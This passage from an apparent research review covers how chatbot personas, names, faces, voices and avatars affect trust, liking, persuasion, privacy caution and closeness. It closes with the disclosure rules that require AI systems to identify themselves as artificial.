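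The gap in liking between human and artificial partners was much smaller when they looked alike (*g* = −0.06) than when they looked different (*g* = −0.54). The gap in perceived competence also shrank, from −0.61 to −0.17. These results don't show that giving a chatbot a human face would make people like it more, because they come from comparing different studies, and two partners can look alike because both appear only as text.

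Machines also compared worse with humans in imagined encounters than in real ones. Zhou and colleagues pooled ratings of qualities such as empathy, rapport and attentiveness to customers. Machines scored 0.71 standard deviations below humans when people only read about an interaction, but scored about the same as humans when people took part in one. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so few can have tested assistants like those of late 2026.

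### What customers think and what they do

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combines 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers, with about 282,000 participants in total. The studies compared human employees with robots, chatbots or algorithms.

They reported correlations instead of *g*. With two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts approximately to

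*g* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

Overall, customers responded slightly worse to automated agents than to people (a correlation of −0.127, or a *g* of about −0.26), but the size of the difference depended on what the researchers measured.

| Customers' response | All automated agents (*r*) | Chatbots only (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the agent seemed | −0.38 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| How warm it seemed | −0.23 | −0.05 (not significant) |
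| How competent it seemed | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Opinion of the agent, such as trust | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Opinion of the company | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Intentions toward the company | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Behavior toward the company, such as buying | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers have reservations about automated agents but buy from them just as they would from people. That conclusion is a little too strong for chatbots, because only eight of the 261 chatbot results measured behavior, too few to establish that customers treat chatbots and employees alike. Seven of those eight make up the last row of the table.

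The figure for opinions of chatbots seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people trust artificial partners about as much as human ones. But "opinion of the agent" covers more than trust, and about 70% of the studies in the customer meta-analysis used imagined scenarios. If people judge chatbots more harshly when imagining them than when using them, the gap in opinions would be smaller in real use.

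Neither meta-analysis pooled ratings of eeriness, so these results help to compare the positions on personas but say little about the uncanny valley effect.

### A name helps, but a face may not

Chatbots with names came closer to matching human employees than chatbots without them. In Gelbrich and colleagues' model, the shortfall, expressed as a correlation, was 0.01 for named chatbots and about 0.20 for unnamed ones. The researchers recommend naming chatbots because it costs almost nothing.

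Looking human had the opposite effect. Two coders rated the appearance of each agent from 1 (not at all humanlike) to 9 (very humanlike). More humanlike robots did better against employees, whereas more humanlike chatbots did worse. A curve fitted the chatbot results better than a straight line:

*E* = constant − 0.209*H* + 0.018*H*²,

where *E* is how customers responded to the chatbot relative to a human employee and *H* is how human the chatbot looked. The curve reaches its lowest point at *H* = 0.209 / (2 × 0.018), or about 5.8. Between a plain icon at 1 and that point, *E* falls by about 0.42. It then recovers by about 0.18 as *H* rises to 9.

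This looks like an uncanny valley, but it differs from Mori's in three ways. There is no first peak, because the plainest chatbots did best. The low point is near the middle of the scale, where Gelbrich and colleagues place cartoonish and stylized characters, not almost-human ones. And *E* combines responses such as trust and intention to buy, not eeriness. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that a face distracts people from the conversation. They advise companies to use a simple icon or, as a second choice, a very humanlike avatar, and they warn against cartoonish helpers such as Clippy, the animated paper clip in older versions of Microsoft Office.

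That warning conflicts with the usual advice to stylize an avatar if it can't be fully realistic. The experiments on distorted faces provide better evidence about eeriness, because they compared altered versions of the same face. Gelbrich and colleagues compared chatbots from different studies, and those chatbots also differed in age, purpose and quality. A cheerful cartoon may have done badly because it belonged to a poor chatbot. The result for names has the same weakness, since a company that named its chatbot may also have put more work into its answers.

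Wording is another easy way to create a persona, and even small changes to it can alter a chatbot's apparent character. In *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) showed 168 people short messages with or without simple conversational cues. Sociable cues, responsive cues and a combination of the two each affected people's perceptions of the chatbot differently.

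An assistant may be able to seem warm without seeming human. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) extended the customer meta-analysis to 1,191 effect sizes and compared two models. In one, people have to see an agent as humanlike before they see it as warm and competent. In the other, all three impressions form separately. The second model did better, which suggests that developers can make an assistant kinder and more capable without making it seem more like a person. Miederer and colleagues call this initial evidence, and correlations between ratings can't establish which impression comes first. If they are right, though, developers can make an assistant pleasant and keep it recognizably artificial with much less conflict between the two goals than is often supposed.

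### Does eeriness reduce trust?

Developers have a practical reason to avoid making assistants eerie if eeriness lowers people's trust. Alipour and colleagues found 53 studies that had measured both eeriness and trust. Many reported that the uncanny valley effect lowers trust, while others found no significant effect.

The main weaknesses of these studies are that most used still images or imagined situations, and most asked people how much they trusted an agent instead of observing whether they relied on it. Several also failed to make any of their agents eerie, so they couldn't test how eeriness affects trust and aren't evidence that it is harmless.

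How much people say they trust an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. The weak results from Mathur and Reichling's investment game also suggest that people may rely on a robot whose face they dislike.

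An eerie assistant could still fail commercially. Participants in an experiment usually have to finish the task with whichever agent they get, whereas customers who find an assistant creepy can close the app. A study that measured trust only among people who kept using an assistant would leave out those who quit. To measure how many users eeriness drives away, researchers would have to let people choose between assistants, or stop using one, over several weeks.

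### Text, voice or avatar

Comparing products can't separate the effect of a face or voice from the effect of conversation quality. A better experiment varies the face or voice while keeping the conversations similar.

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) had 92 people talk to an AI for about seven minutes. In three of the four groups, the AI played the participant several decades older, through text, a voice or a photorealistic avatar with the participant's aged face. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. The researchers wanted to strengthen *future self-continuity*, a person's sense of connection to their future self, which other studies have linked to better financial and health decisions.

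All three versions of the future self strengthened this sense of connection more than the neutral chatbot did, with no significant differences among them. The avatar made the future self most vivid, raising the vividness score by 1.08 points more than the neutral chatbot did, compared with 0.88 for the voice and 0.86 for text.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its form, but their experiment is too small to show that form doesn't matter. With about 23 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, unless adjusting for people's initial scores made it much more sensitive. People who found the conversation more persuasive did benefit more, but that may be because people who have just been moved by a conversation are likely to call it persuasive.

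Whether people used text, a voice or an avatar may have influenced what they talked about. Careers made up 52.6% of the topics in the text conversations, while people using the voice or avatar more often reflected on life in general. If a larger study finds the same pattern, a developer might choose text for planning and a voice for more personal conversations.

A larger experiment did find an advantage for avatars. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups spoke about sustainable shopping, each with a different avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Participants chose between products on a screen before and after.

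All four avatars increased sustainable choices more than the chatbot did, though nobody actually bought anything. The chatbot had the same environmental facts but did hardly better than no conversation. The most useful comparison is between the chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, because neither had a famous identity or a special message. But the avatar had both a face and a voice, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

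These results don't necessarily contradict *Future You*, which could easily have missed a moderate advantage for avatars. Its text chatbot also told a personal story, whereas the sustainability chatbot was deliberately bland. A face and voice may add more when the conversation has little else to hold people's interest.

The whale did at least as well as the human avatars, though it didn't significantly outperform all the other avatars. It was the only avatar to improve environmental attitudes significantly more than no conversation did. Among the 287 people who returned two months later, those in the whale group still made more sustainable choices than those who'd had no conversation, although some participants had taken part in another session in between. These results suggest that an avatar can be persuasive without looking human.

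Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave all four avatars a slightly animated look to avoid the uncanny valley. They didn't measure eeriness, so their experiment can't show whether this worked. But they found that stylized avatars can be effective, which is hard to reconcile with Gelbrich and colleagues' advice never to use them.

### AI colleagues with faces

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick reported an experiment in which 189 knowledge workers did tasks with three AI colleagues in a virtual office. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, all three used the same model. One appeared as a text chat window, one as a small robot and one as a person, either a woman named Johanna or a man named Johan. Participants rated each colleague, then divided resources for further development among the three. The researchers treated these resources as a kind of pay.

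The humanlike colleague received more trust, credit and pay than the robot or the chat window. The robot received about as much trust and credit as the chat window, so a body and a few human features were not enough to help. These results support using human cues and show no sign of an uncanny valley. But three very different designs are too few to rule out a valley, and the reported ratings don't measure eeriness.

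Participants paid Johanna, a female-looking AI agent, less than Johan, a male one, for the same work. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) adds that people tend to trust male agents more. IT之家, however, reports a significant difference only in pay, not in trust or credit. Most participants didn't think the agent's gender would affect their judgment. The Irish Times' *Female-looking AI agents were paid less than male ones in virtual office* (2026) describes the result as a sign that people may carry workplace gender bias over to AI.

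The earlier Swiss interviews, which used a chat window, a desk robot and humanlike agents with the same two names, help explain why people might favor the humanlike agents. Workers turned to face Johan or Johanna, waved and said "please" and "thank you", while they mostly gave the desk robot commands. Several said a face made them more comfortable. But the chat agent's answers were limited to 25 words. If the Limerick experiment had a similar limit, people there may have favored the humanlike agents partly because the chat window was less helpful.

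Some of the Swiss workers found the humanlike agents unsettling, and some felt worthless or less independent when they relied heavily on an AI. Those feelings may have had little to do with the uncanny valley, because an agent that does part of someone's job faster than they can is threatening however well its face is designed.

Other studies have found that giving an AI a gender changes how people treat it. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* reports that people were more likely to exploit AI partners labeled female and to distrust those labeled male, just as they were with human partners. The distrust of male agents doesn't fit Euronews' account of the Limerick experiment. The labels may have different effects when people cooperate for a reward than when they judge a colleague's work.

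Matching a persona to the user may backfire. Becker (2026), in a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes a study of avatars that conduct job interviews. Applicants mostly trusted the avatars until they were rejected. Among those rejected, the ones who shared the avatar's gender or skin color felt most unfairly treated. Perhaps people expect more sympathy from someone like themselves, in which case the resemblance is another human cue that raises expectations the avatar doesn't meet.

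### Comfort and caution

A persona that makes people comfortable may also make them less careful. The October 2026 University of Kansas press release *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed using it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

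In the study, human likeness was linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, explains that people can't easily judge what is behind a voice assistant, so they rely on their feelings. Perceived risk also fell at an increasing rate as people became more comfortable.

A survey can't establish that human likeness causes people to disregard risks, though the press release's title suggests it does. People who worry little about privacy may enjoy voice assistants more and be more inclined to describe them in human terms. The survey also measured how risky the assistants seemed, not what people told them. In a better test, researchers would give people the same assistant with either a natural or a robotic voice and record whether they told it their address or bank details.

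Zhou and colleagues found that people revealed about as much about themselves to artificial partners as to human ones, so knowing that a partner is a machine doesn't by itself make people guarded. That may be harmless if the machine keeps no record, but it matters more with a commercial assistant, which may store a conversation long after a human listener would have forgotten it.

### The cost of an honest label

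A persona sometimes works best when people don't know it is artificial. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which 492 people exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers by text, a procedure psychologists use to help strangers become close quickly. Either a person or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. In emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labeled the AI as human.

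This is the clearest conflict between comfort and honest labeling. The AI evidently wrote answers that could make people feel close to it, but it lost its advantage when the author was labeled as an AI. A company that wants users to feel close to its assistant therefore has a reason to make the label easy to overlook. But users who feel close to an assistant because they think it is a person have been deceived, and they may share secrets or follow advice because of a relationship that doesn't exist.

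Reminders within a conversation can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbots that behave like companions, Americans liked a chatbot less and had less confidence in its abilities when it mentioned being an AI. But they reacted at least as badly when it made claims about its relationship with the user, which lowered their ratings of its likability, its human likeness and both kinds of trust the study measured. Developers therefore can't assume that people will prefer a chatbot that pretends to be close to them over one that admits what it is.

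Choi and Magee reported in July 2026 that disclosing the use of AI could make emotional advertisements eerier, which would fit the mind explanation. But people know that advertisements are meant to sell them something, so they may react differently to an assistant they chose to use.

Labeling a chatbot as a machine is sometimes an advantage. Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers preferred chatbots to human employees when the subject was embarrassing, such as buying medicine for diarrhea. Miederer and colleagues found that people considered automated agents no less competent than humans when a task could hurt their self-esteem. A machine can't think less of someone, so there is good reason to make clear that a chatbot answering questions about incontinence isn't a person.

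The conflict is therefore strongest for assistants that offer friendship or emotional support, because people value those things partly for the person behind them. It is much weaker for an assistant that books flights or explains a bill. That assistant can have a name and a pleasant manner, and users who know it is artificial still get everything they need from it.

### Disclosure rules

By December 2026, the EU, California and China all required at least some assistants to identify themselves as artificial. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. Users must be told by the start of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

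California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and maintain a relationship over time, but not those that only provide customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it isn't. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI whether or not it could be mistaken for a human and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours.

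China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, require providers to make clear to users that they are interacting with an AI. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

Under both the European and Californian rules, whether a company must disclose that its system is a machine depends on how convincingly human the system seems. A telephone assistant with a robotic voice might have qualified for the EU's exception, because callers could hear at once that it was a machine, but one that laughs, hesitates and interrupts like a person probably wouldn't. In California, more chatbots will need a notice as more become able to mislead a reasonable person.

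Telling users at the start that a companion is an AI may not be enough for a relationship that lasts months. The results on self-disclosure suggest that users may remember this and still respond to the companion as a friend. Repeated reminders can help users who forget, but nobody has shown that they make people more careful, and *CompanionSim* suggests that they could make the chatbot less likable. Researchers could test the effects of reminders by varying how often an assistant identifies itself as an AI over several weeks, and measuring what people reveal to it and how eerie they find it.

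Some developers have also set their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows companies to give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Because the rule covers only sincere questions, a user can still set up a story in which Claude plays a human character.

This rule permits a warm, humanlike persona but forbids it from denying that it is an AI, the lie that would make it most effective. Its weakness is that it protects only people who ask whether they are talking to an AI. A flat voice or a stiff face used to prompt that question, but a user who notices nothing odd has little reason to ask.
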